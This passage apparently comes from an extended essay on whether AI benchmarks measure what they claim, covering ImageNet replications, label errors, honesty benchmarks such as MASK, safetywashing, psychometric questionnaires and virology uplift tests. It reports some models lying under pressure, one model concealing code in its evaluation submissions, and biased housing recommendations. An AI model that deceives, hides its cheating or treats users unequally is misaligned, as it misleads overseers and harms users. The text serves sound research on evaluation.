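Here xᵢ is a photograph, yᵢ is its label, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer, and ℓ is the marking rule. If ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, a model that gets 10,000 of 50,000 photographs wrong has an empirical error of 20%.

The expected error is the average over every photograph that the same process of collection might have produced:

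R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Nobody can calculate this directly, because nobody knows the full distribution of photographs X and labels Y. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together allow the first quantity to estimate the second. The test data must be independent of the model and drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and there must be enough of it. Weaker conditions sometimes suffice.

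ImageNet easily meets the condition about size. Most papers use its 50,000 validation photographs, which gives a model with 20% error a standard error of about 0.18 percentage points. Nobody can test directly whether the photographs are independent draws from one distribution. There was obvious reason to doubt that the models were independent of the photographs, because researchers had spent years keeping the designs that did well on them. Even without training on these photographs, researchers could have ended up with models that suited them in particular, which is called overfitting to the test.

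### Building the test set again

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, looked for overfitting by recreating the test set. They collected new photographs from roughly the same years on Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet's creators had used. At least ten paid online workers judged whether each photograph showed a given class. The share who said yes is the photograph's selection frequency. The researchers then chose 10,000 photographs with selection frequencies similar to those in the original set and removed labelling errors by hand.

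Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models' ranking hardly changed. The top model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. The top model slipped to third and the fourth-place model rose to first, while AlexNet stayed in 64th place.

Chance could explain only about one point of the drop. That left overfitting, or some difference between the old and new photographs. A straight line describes the results well:

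new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 70% on the old set would score 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% would score 68.6%. A ten-point gain on the old photographs therefore corresponded to a gain of about eleven points on the new ones. Overfitting should have made gains smaller on the new photographs than on the old ones, since the later models came from more years of tuning on the same test. If half of every improvement had come from suiting the old photographs, a ten-point gain on them would have produced only a five-point gain on the new ones.

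The researchers concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. They supported this by choosing two further test sets from the same pool:

| How they chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest selection frequency in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

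All three sets had correct labels, but accuracy varied by about 14 points between them. That is as large as the range in accuracy across nearly all the neural networks developed after AlexNet.

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later found a flaw in the matching. Selection frequencies based on a handful of workers are noisy, so some photographs chosen using these frequencies can be harder to recognise than the numbers suggest. After remeasuring the frequencies and correcting for the bias, the researchers could explain all but 3.6 (± 1.5) of the 11.7 points. This strengthens the case against overfitting but does not rule overfitting out. Recht and colleagues acknowledged that it might have contributed about equally to every model's drop in accuracy, which would not show up in the slope.

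Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the generalization link as well supported, despite some remaining concern about overfitting. They discuss the drop mainly under extrapolation, which treats the new photographs as a different kind of task, even though Recht and colleagues had tried hard to keep the task the same. Under either heading, someone who expected 83% accuracy on fresh Flickr photographs of the same classes would have been wrong by more than ten points.

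### Different photographs, then different classes

Later datasets departed further from the original. To build LAIONet, Shirali and Hardt (2023, *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*) searched 400 million web images for ImageNet's classes, using only the text that accompanied each image. Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 points less accurate on the new images. These did not seem harder, because CLIP, a model that matches images with text, did almost equally well on both sets, but the images within a class varied more. Shirali and Hardt argue that ImageNet's workers favoured typical examples because they saw each picture before accepting it, whereas selection by text alone favours such examples much less. Freiesleben and Zezulka also cite LAIONet as evidence of stable rankings, though Shirali and Hardt's paper is mainly about why accuracy falls.

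In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) replaced the classes too. Their dataset has 1,000 classes that are not in ImageNet, with labels that no person checked. They trained nine well-known designs on it from scratch and limited tuning in advance, so that they could not keep adjusting until the familiar order appeared. The designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. AlexNet's accuracy was about 40% instead of 57%, and the best design's was about 60% instead of 85%, so the best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets. Across all nine designs, the relative improvements on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99.

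These studies support two different claims about rankings. Recht and colleagues tested finished models on new photographs, so their result concerns which trained model is better. Salaudeen and Hardt trained each design again to compare the designs themselves, and their result suggests that researchers would have picked the same winners if they had spent the decade competing on another dataset. They limit this conclusion to progress in developing models and warn against extending it to scores as measures of what a model can do.

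### Why the order can survive

Recht and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of how accuracy can fall while the order stays the same. Each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of the photographs follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Accuracy is then

Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take two classifiers with skills of 1.5 and 1.0, and let σ be 1. If μ is 0, their accuracies are 86% and 76%. If μ rises to 0.5, they fall to 76% and 64%. The better classifier is still ahead, and it has lost slightly less, as the better models did on the recreated test.

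Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It assumes that a single number describes a classifier's skill on both test sets. If another dataset requires different skills, the classifiers' ranking can change.

In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018), Kornblith, Shlens and Le adapted 16 networks to 12 other datasets and found that networks that did better on ImageNet usually did better on these too. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt pointed out that all 12 datasets had come from the web. They adapted 19 networks to six datasets that people had collected for practical purposes. The table combines their main results with rank correlations from an appendix to the preprint. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

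| Task | Gain for 10 more points on ImageNet, networks above 70% | Rank correlation with ImageNet, all 19 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 1.1 points | 0.58 |
| Severity of diabetic eye disease | 0.1 points | 0.30 |
| Proteins in human cells | 2.9 points | 0.65 |
| Melanoma | 0.5 points | 0.77 |
| Disease in cassava leaves | 0.2 points | 0.52 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.0 points | 0.47 |

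On four of the six tasks, newer designs did little or no better once networks were reasonably good on ImageNet. For the satellite images, this may be because most networks were already close to 99% accuracy. That does not explain the result for eye disease, because the researchers improved scores there with extra training data and more varied versions of the existing images. So the ranking claim holds well for everyday photographs from the web but is much weaker for medical and scientific images.

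### What counts as the right answer

ImageNet gives each photograph one label, although many photographs show several things. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites an estimate by Shankar and colleagues that roughly 20% of the photographs have more than one valid label. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that in nearly a third of photographs with several objects, the official label does not name the object that people would most likely call the main one.

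The contest dealt with this through the top-5 metric, which counts an answer as correct if the official label is among the model's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka show how badly this can work. If the official label is "miniature schnauzer", a model that guesses that breed along with a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan gets full credit. Another model, given a picture of a dog sitting in a street, guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign. All five are plausible, but the model gets no credit because the exact breed is missing.

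Beyer and colleagues proposed a better rule in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). They had people review the possible labels for each photograph, and counted a model's first guess as correct if it matched any label the reviewers kept. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that rankings are largely consistent across metrics, but differences between models shrink when several labels are acceptable.

Most of the models in these comparisons are now of historical interest, but Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, describe first-guess accuracy on ImageNet as still the most commonly reported metric in visual recognition. They relabelled the whole validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the photographs needed several labels, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. The share needing several labels depends partly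 on the annotators' instructions, which were to mark whatever stood out at first sight, after an earlier attempt to mark every visible object had proved too subjective.

Corrected labels help some models more than others. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models under the old labels and under new ones for 625 classes. EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet, stayed at about 90%. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, narrowing the gap from 13.7 points to 7.7. The new marking is more lenient, so scores should rise somewhat, but leniency alone does not explain why EVA-02 gained nothing.

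A better explanation comes from 1,894 photographs for which the annotators chose a single label that differed from the official one. EVA-02 was right on only 26.8% of these and came 12th of the 13 models, while GPT-4o was right on 38.3% and came second. A network trained on ImageNet probably learns the dataset's labelling habits as well as how to recognise objects, and both raise its score on the old labels. The part of the score that comes from those habits is construct-irrelevant variance. It changed the ranking only slightly. The top two and bottom six models kept their places, and the five in between moved by one or two.

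Label errors can matter even more in harder tests derived from ImageNet. One way to build such a test is to keep the images that an existing model gets wrong, but this also selects images with wrong labels. Similarly, o3's failures on SWE-bench Verified included many faulty problems. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that on ImageNet-Hard, 31% to 37% of the original errors by the five most accurate models were on images that the study's judges considered mislabelled.

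### A narrower claim with a different weak point

Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet error rates are weak evidence of error rates on image classification in general. The extrapolation link fails because accuracy drops sharply even on similar photographs. A claim about how models rank is much better supported, and they consider it sufficient for tracking engineering progress.

Which errors matter depends on the claim. As with METR's trend, an error that affects every model equally doesn't change a ranking. The main worry in comparing EVA-02 with GPT-4o is therefore that the labels favour models trained on ImageNet, which is a weakness in the construct link. If someone uses the same ranking to choose a network for eye scans, extrapolation is again the weakest link, because the models may rank differently on those images.

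A ranking also leaves out much of what a user needs to know. Suppose a conservation group wants to sort camera-trap photographs and can accept errors in up to 5% of them. A ranking of two networks doesn't show whether either meets that limit, or whether the better one is worth a higher price. The best choice may also vary with the task. *LOVM* (2023), a paper on choosing between models that combine images and text, found that an ImageNet ranking misses such changes because it is the same for every dataset.

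Comparisons with people are particularly doubtful. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) estimated human top-5 error at 5.1%, so a model's 3.57% in 2015 looked better than human. But the estimate came from one trained person who labelled 1,500 images, and a second person who labelled 258 had an error rate of 12.0%. On the recreated test, the best model's top-5 error rose from about 4% to 10%. Recht and colleagues did not test people on those photographs, but they did for CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset they had also recreated, and found that the new images hardest for models were not significantly harder for people. If the same is true of ImageNet, a person with 5% error would do better than the model on the new photographs. The evidence for stable rankings comes from comparing models with each other and may not extend to people.

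### When every model does badly

Freiesleben and Zezulka's second case is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, in which researchers submitted 160 models that predicted how 15-year-olds in a long-running American survey were doing, for example in their school grades or their family's finances. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for lay-offs. The question is whether such low absolute scores mean that life outcomes are unpredictable, and the models' ranking hardly matters to it. The scores support that conclusion only if the models came close to the best possible prediction and the survey had measured the relevant facts. Both conditions are doubtful. The survey data covered only 4,242 families for 12,942 variables, which is little data for learning complicated patterns. Other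 researchers interviewed 40 of the children and their families and found that the survey had recorded some things too coarsely and missed others, such as one girl's strong support from people outside her immediate family. Some important events had also happened after the survey interviews. A separate study of people in their 40s reached 0.53 for hourly wages on the same scale. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore support a narrower claim, that predictions from the data normally available are likely to be poor, especially for young people in marginalised groups.

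## Benchmarks labelled as measures of honesty or safety

ImageNet is labelled as a test of image classification, and its photographs are examples of that task. Honesty and safety are attributes, and a set of questions can only provide evidence of them. A benchmark labelled as measuring either one therefore depends mostly on its construct link, the inference from test performance to the attribute.

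TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021, has 817 questions in 38 categories. They wrote questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. One example is whether coughing can stop a heart attack. A model loses credit if it repeats the misconception. Although the benchmark is named for truthfulness, people easily read a high score as a sign of honesty. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that many benchmarks presented as measures of honesty measure accuracy instead.

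An honest speaker says what they think is true, and may still be wrong. One TruthfulQA question is whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Suppose one model has learned from medical texts that it can't, and another has learned the myth that it can. If both report what they have learned, they are equally honest, but only the first is marked correct. Training the second model on more medical texts, or on TruthfulQA's published answers, would raise its score without making it more honest.

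The relation between knowledge and the score has also changed. In 2021, the largest models generally did worst, and Lin, Hilton and Evans suggested that they were better at imitating misconceptions in human writing. By 2025, according to Ren and colleagues, most leading models scored well on benchmarks of truthfulness. This change is poor evidence that large models were once unusually dishonest and later became honest.

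### Comparing what a model says with what it believes

Ren and colleagues designed the MASK benchmark (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) to separate honesty from accuracy. They first record a model's answer when nothing pushes it towards a falsehood, and treat this as its belief. They then put the model in a situation that encourages it to say something else. Accuracy is how well the belief matches the facts, while honesty depends on whether the statement contradicts the belief.

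The coughing question shows the four possible results:

| Belief | Statement under pressure | Accurate belief? | Honest statement? | Credit for a true statement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coughing doesn't help | It doesn't help | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coughing doesn't help | It helps | Yes | No | No |
| Coughing helps | It helps | No | Yes | No |
| Coughing helps | It doesn't help | No | No | Yes |

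A test that checks only whether the statement is true scores honesty incorrectly in the last two rows, because it penalises an honest mistake and rewards a lie that happens to be true.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which uses MASK, describes the benchmark as having more than 1,500 examples, selected and edited by people, that cover six kinds of pressure. Some examples concern well-known facts. Others give the model private facts and encourage it to mislead the user about them, or give it the chance to defend a falsehood it has already told. The rest involve inventing statistics, continuing a draft that contains falsehoods, and writing disinformation on request.

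Ren and colleagues found that larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. Leading models that did well on truthfulness benchmarks often lied under pressure. This is good evidence that a high truthfulness score doesn't support a claim about honesty.

It is weaker evidence that MASK itself measures honesty. The pressure is usually an instruction, so a model may contradict its belief because it follows instructions. Someone who asks for disinformation knows what they are getting, so the model doesn't deceive them, although it may help deceive others. One could reasonably call this a failure to refuse a harmful request rather than a lie. If refusing to answer doesn't count as lying, a developer could also make a model look more honest by training it to refuse more often.

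The model's belief is also inferred. In the examples with private facts, the researchers don't ask the model what it believes, because the instructions already contain the facts. In the other examples, they rely on answers the model gives without pressure, but those answers are also statements. A model that gave the same false answer with and without pressure would look honest but mistaken.

Claiming only that a model often contradicts answers it gives or facts it has received elsewhere, when put under these six kinds of pressure, avoids most of these problems. Calling this dishonesty requires showing that MASK scores correlate with other signs of honesty and don't merely reflect obedience.

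### What a test should and shouldn't correlate with

In psychology, convergent evidence is a correlation between tests that should measure the same attribute, preferably by different methods, and discriminant evidence is a low correlation between tests that should measure different things. Convergent evidence for MASK might come from coding tasks, where models with high MASK scores should also admit when they have cheated, unlike GPT-5.6 Sol, which concealed code in its submissions to METR. For discriminant evidence, researchers could check whether MASK scores merely reflect how readily models follow harmless instructions to play a role.

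A latent factor model is a way to explain a whole table of correlations with a few unobserved variables. In the simplest version, model i's score on test j is

xᵢⱼ = λⱼgᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here gᵢ is the model's general capability, the loading λⱼ is how strongly test j follows capability, and eᵢⱼ is everything else that affects the score, including chance. If all scores are on a standard scale and the eᵢⱼ terms are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

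Suppose mathematics and coding tests have loadings of 0.9, and a knowledge test has 0.8. Two benchmarks both carry the label "safety". Benchmark A has a loading of 0.8 and benchmark B has 0.1. The correlations across models would then be:

| | Mathematics | Coding | Knowledge | "Safety" A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.81 | | | |
| Knowledge | 0.72 | 0.72 | | |
| "Safety" A | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.64 | |
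| "Safety" B | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Without the labels, a reader would group A with the capability tests. It fails on discriminant evidence because it correlates strongly with mathematics, and on convergent evidence because it hardly correlates with the other safety benchmark. B's low correlations don't show that it is a good measure of safety, because random scores would also have low correlations.

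### "Safetywashing" and what came after

*Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of chat models' scores on dozens of safety benchmarks with the models' general capabilities and the computing power used to train them. Many of these scores correlated highly with capability. The paper used "safetywashing" to mean misrepresenting ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety. It argued that safety research should look for improvements in safety that are large relative to other improvements, and that scores closely tied to capability make such improvements hard to see.

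The study also warns that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, lists the study's finding among the reasons to doubt what benchmarks measure. It also notes that most safety benchmarks were new, citing a survey in which about 46% dated from 2023 alone.

Later work has complicated the idea of "general capability". *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed results from a public leaderboard of open models. An ordinary latent factor model produced one dominant factor that seemed to be a proxy for model size. Psychologists' factor models don't account for size because human test takers have no equivalent of a parameter count, the number of adjustable values in a language model.

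In Kearns's "structured capabilities model", size affects several capabilities, which in turn affect the scores, with some measurement error. This model fitted the results better once Kearns accounted for its complexity, and no dominant size factor remained. It also predicted results on held-out tasks better than a rival method that condensed the benchmark scores into a few capability estimates and ignored measurement error. The tasks tested language and reasoning, so the thesis doesn't show which safety benchmarks would still follow capability after this correction.

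The general factor may also change as developers build new kinds of models. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, cites a study by Ilić and Gignac in which scores on all 12 tests tended to rise together across 591 models. Reynolds also cites preliminary work by Krakauer on four benchmarks, in which a single component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and 2024. When Krakauer added models that reason at length before answering, the share fell to 64%. Four benchmarks are too few to establish a second factor, but a correlation with "capability" from 2024 may not hold for the models of 2026.

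### What a high correlation leaves open

*Safetywashing* treats a high correlation as a sign that a safety benchmark is measuring capability. That is a reasonable suspicion, but the benchmark may be measuring something else as well. Suppose benchmark A and another safety benchmark, C, both have a loading of 0.8 on capability and a loading of 0.4 on honesty, and that honesty is unrelated to capability. Each still correlates at 0.72 with mathematics, exactly as A did in the table. But their correlation with each other is now

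0.8 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.80

Capability alone would produce a correlation of only 0.64 between A and C. Among models of equal capability, A and C would still correlate at 0.16/0.36, or about 0.44. Researchers can't see this from the benchmarks' high correlation with mathematics, so they have to check whether safety benchmarks still agree with each other after accounting for capability. Even if they do, the remaining correlation might come from obedience or familiarity with a question format rather than honesty.

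Capability can also directly improve the attribute a benchmark is meant to measure. A model that can't recognise a dangerous drug interaction can't reliably warn a patient about it, so greater medical knowledge makes a model's medical advice safer. A test of such warnings shouldn't be dismissed because its scores rise with medical knowledge. The same correlation is much more damaging for a benchmark of honesty, because a model that gives a wrong answer out of ignorance isn't being dishonest.

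The correlation also depends on which models are sampled. Companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training. If so, capability and safety scores would rise together even if neither affected the other. A sample ranging from tiny models to the largest ones will usually produce a higher correlation than a sample of close competitors, because its models vary more in capability.

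A company's claim of progress on safety is best judged by comparing the gain in safety score with the gain that capability alone would predict. If safety scores usually rise by 8 points when capability scores rise by 10, a new model that gains 10 points on capability and 9 on safety has improved by only one point more than expected, which may be noise. The 9-point gain could still be good for users, but it is poor evidence that a new safety method worked.

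### Questionnaires that agree with each other

Some researchers give models psychological questionnaires designed for people. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values. In the sexism test, for example, the model chooses a number to show how far it agrees with statements such as "Women are too easily offended".

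In people, scores on these tests correlate in ways that psychological theory predicts. The researchers found the same pattern across models, which is the usual kind of convergent evidence. Sexism correlated with racism at 0.47, and respect for authority correlated at 0.43 with benevolent sexism, which portrays women as pure and in need of protection. Concern for fairness correlated with hostile sexism at −0.37.

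They then compared the scores with what the models did. The models wrote reference letters for men and women to test for sexism, recommended neighbourhoods to people who differed only in stated race to test for racism, and gave advice on dilemmas to test morality. The test scores had weak positive or negative correlations with behaviour, so they did not predict it as they should have. The correlations were negative for sexism and racism, so models that looked less prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to behave with more bias. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but wrote letters that described women with many words about warmth and kindness.

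Reynolds uses this study to distinguish evidence that converges from evidence that forms a chain. Agreement between the questionnaires is evidence about what they measure, but it doesn't support the next step, inferring behaviour from a score.

The agreement itself is also weaker evidence than it looks. With 17 models, an approximate 95% interval around the correlation of 0.47 runs from just below zero to nearly 0.8, and the intervals around the other two correlations also include zero. These intervals are too narrow, because several models came from the same families. A simple rival explanation is that safety training may teach a model to disagree with any obviously offensive statement, which would lower its sexism and racism scores together. Jung and colleagues similarly suggest that direct questions about sensitive topics trigger safeguards that a request for a reference letter does not.

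Some answers also depended on the format. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism items, so its score depends largely on that order.

The measures of behaviour also have problems. To score the letters, the researchers counted words from published lists and compared how often they appeared in letters about men and about women. The list of "communal" (stereotypically female) words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Because "her" is the feminine form of both "him" and "his", letters about women will contain more words from this list even if they are otherwise identical. All the models received sexism scores between 1.42 and 1.75, where 1 means no difference between the sexes. Grammar may partly explain why the scores are above 1. The range is also so narrow that chance differences between runs could change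 the ranking of many models.

The housing task separates the models much more clearly, but its scores rise with model size. It measures the gap between white and Black users in how prosperous the recommended neighbourhoods are. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap grew steadily from 0.86 for the smallest model to 3.21 for the largest. The tiny Gemma 3 1B had almost no gap. A small model may not know which parts of Chicago are wealthy, in which case it can't steer anyone towards them. Larger models may both know the neighbourhoods better and recognise racist statements better, which would produce a negative correlation between questionnaire and behaviour. Asking each model to rank the neighbourhoods by wealth would help test this.

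Whatever the cause, the larger models recommended poorer neighbourhoods to Black users. A company that relied on the questionnaire would have missed this, so the study shows that a low racism score doesn't mean equal treatment. It doesn't establish which model is most prejudiced.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared a new questionnaire with an established personality test using a multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations between several traits, each measured in several ways. Models answer both tests by describing themselves, so the researchers also collected ratings of 2,500 samples of behaviour. They relied mainly on human raters because AI judges might share the errors of the models they were judging.

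*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) cautions that many comparisons between questionnaire answers and behaviour use measures of behaviour that nobody has independently validated, or tasks that still resemble questionnaires. When a questionnaire and a measure of behaviour disagree, either could be inaccurate.

### What makes a test a measure of anything?

These difficulties reflect an underlying dispute about what it would take for a benchmark to measure honesty at all. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three answers.

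The strictest account of validity comes from Denny Borsboom and colleagues, who argued in 2004 that a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. A thermometer measures temperature because temperature exists and moves the mercury. This account explains why correlations are never enough to establish validity. If honesty and obedience always occurred together, a test of one would correlate perfectly with the other, but it would still measure only the one that caused the answers.

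Freiesleben objects that nobody knows what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning or morality, rather than behave in ways that resemble them. Defenders can look for the cause inside the model, where researchers have found mechanisms for narrow things such as a particular landmark or simple addition, but Freiesleben considers this far from a mechanism for reasoning. They could also say that if no attribute exists, people should stop claiming to measure one. He finds this too restrictive because words such as "reasoning" help people describe and predict what models do.

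Honesty may fit the causal account better than reasoning does. Ren and colleagues report that they raised MASK scores with representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs. Researchers can therefore manipulate something inside the model that affects the scores, but this doesn't prove that it is honesty. Making a model less willing to play a role might also raise its scores.

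Kane's approach does not require deciding whether the trait being measured exists. The claim "this model often contradicts its own answers when a company's instructions encourage it to" does not depend on whether models have beliefs, and it is enough for many decisions. For example, a bank choosing a chatbot for its customers can test for such contradictions under the bank's own instructions.

Cizek, Borsboom and others object that Kane's approach mixes what a score means with how it is used. Freiesleben's main criticism is that the approach doesn't define "reasoning" or "honesty". It evaluates the steps from a score to a claim that uses these words, but their definitions have to come from somewhere else.

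Freiesleben's own answer is the nomological network, which Cronbach and Meehl proposed in 1955. It is a web of predicted relations between an attribute, other attributes and things people can observe. The attribute gets its meaning from its place in the web. For reasoning, Freiesleben starts from a well-supported theory of human abilities in which reasoning covers tasks such as continuing sequences and solving logic problems, and is related to working memory and processing speed. He wants researchers to draw up the network before writing any questions, so they notice which parts of the attribute their test would leave out.

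Borsboom thinks such networks rarely identify a single attribute. Freiesleben replies that psychologists could build only simple ones because it is hard to give the same people dozens of tests, whereas researchers can easily run one model on hundreds. Another worry is that a theory of human minds may not suit models. Freiesleben accepts that a network for models may differ, but thinks the human one is a sensible starting point because people will understand the attributes' names in their human sense.

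In the questionnaire results, the three correlations that Jung and colleagues tested formed a small network and came out as predicted, but behaviour did not. A network made only of self-reports can therefore be coherent and still misleading. Cronbach and Meehl's idea allows a network to include observable behaviour, so this is a reason to build better networks rather than abandon them.

Kane's defenders can accept most of this. Kane wrote that claims about theoretical attributes usually need a network of this kind. Reynolds says that anyone who attributes reasoning to a model needs any theoretical or causal support the attribution requires, which an argument-based audit doesn't supply. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the causal and argument-based accounts as complementary, because the first concerns what exists and the second concerns how people can justify a conclusion.

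The three accounts would still send the developer of an honesty benchmark to do different work:

| Account | What it would demand | What would count against the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Borsboom and colleagues | Evidence that an internal state corresponding to honesty causes the answers | Changing that state leaves the scores the same, or the scores depend on a different state, such as obedience |
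| Kane | A stated claim, with evidence for each step towards it | A step without support, such as from six kinds of pressure to honesty in general |
| Freiesleben | A theory, written in advance, of how honesty relates to knowledge, obedience and behaviour | The predicted relations don't appear |

For most purposes, Kane's approach is the practical place to start because it shows whether anyone needs the word "honesty" at all. If they do, Freiesleben's criticism is correct, and an evaluator has to say what honesty is before checking whether a benchmark measures it.

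### How often benchmarks come with a definition

Many developers skip that step. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed language model benchmarks from six leading conferences. They started with 46,114 articles, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". A language model narrowed these to 522, from which 29 experts chose 445 for full review. The experts answered a fixed set of questions about what each benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims made from it.

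| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Gave a definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave a definition that is contested, among those with a definition | 47.8% |
| Presented some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others of similar attributes | 35.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

The first two rows together show that only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Bean and colleagues say that alignment benchmarks, which made up 8.1% of the total, often concern contested ideas such as "harmlessness".

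The 53.4% is generous because it includes articles that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better, which is much weaker evidence than a test that could have failed. Only the 35.2% that compared their benchmark with similar ones could have provided convergent evidence.

The figures also depend on the reviewers' judgement. Two reviewers read each of 46 articles, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means giving the same answer about 76% of the time. Experts could easily differ on whether a definition is "contested", so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern. The review covers only conference papers, so its results may not apply to the private tests AI companies use before releasing a model.

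Bean and colleagues recommend separately measuring any other skill a task requires. For example, if a benchmark requires world knowledge but isn't supposed to measure it, they advise testing that knowledge first and adjusting the scores. MASK does something similar by recording a model's belief before putting the model under pressure. TruthfulQA has no such step, so its score doesn't distinguish wrong answers caused by ignorance from those caused by dishonesty.

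## Biology benchmarks and laboratory novices: from test answers to real-world risk

A model that answers hard virology questions correctly must have some knowledge of virology, so the construct link causes less trouble here than it does with honesty. The difficult steps come when people use such scores to judge the risk of biological attacks. They usually reason like this:

1. The model answers questions about laboratory work better than experts do.
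2. It would therefore help a novice carry out that work.
3. Its developer should therefore add stronger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests.

The step from the first statement to the second is the extrapolation link, and the step from the second to the third is the decision link. AI Frontiers' commentary *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) took both steps, with a set of multiple-choice questions as its main evidence. It argued that public chatbots had raised biological risk "by orders of magnitude" because they gave hundreds of millions of people skills that had belonged to a few hundred leading virologists.

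### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics, developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure how well a model can help with practical laboratory problems. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own experience. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. This left 322 questions, 221 of them with images. SecureBio left out the most hazardous material. It also notes that the test doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, since scientists use all the methods in it for ordinary research.

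In the multiple-choice version, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false one. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test in 2025 and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered.

The strict marking magnifies differences in knowledge. Suppose every question has seven statements, and someone judges each one correctly 81% of the time, independently of the others. They would get 0.81⁷, or about 23%, of the questions right. Someone who judges 89% of the statements correctly would get about 44%. A fairly modest improvement on single statements can therefore double the score.

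Scores have risen since. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives that model's score as about 54%, higher than any expert SecureBio had tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, used only the 107 questions that need no image, out of 279 in a July 2026 edition of the test. On these, experts scored 21.1% and the best of 13 models, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%. GLM-5.2's score can't be compared directly with o3's 43.8%, and leaving out the images removes a skill that matters when a scientist has to judge whether cells look healthy. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) had already found that developers sometimes report the same benchmark differently, with the VCT as an example. Still, leading models now score more than twice as high as virologists.

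The comparison with experts can make the extrapolation look safer than it is. Virologists usually learn the answers to such questions by doing the work, so one who scores well probably has practical skill too. A novice who gets the same answers from a model hasn't had that practice.

### Novices answering the questions

Researchers can ask whether novices get correct answers from a model before asking whether it helps them in the laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested this on eight sets of biology tasks. "Uplift" means the improvement a model gives people over what they could do with the internet alone. For the written and multiple-choice tasks, ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without several mid-2025 models.

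On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts scored 22.2%. So people who knew little biology could obtain much of the knowledge that the test measures. But some may have just passed on what a model told them, since about four in five of the study's participants who had models asked them for direct answers to key questions. Models working alone often did better than novices using them.

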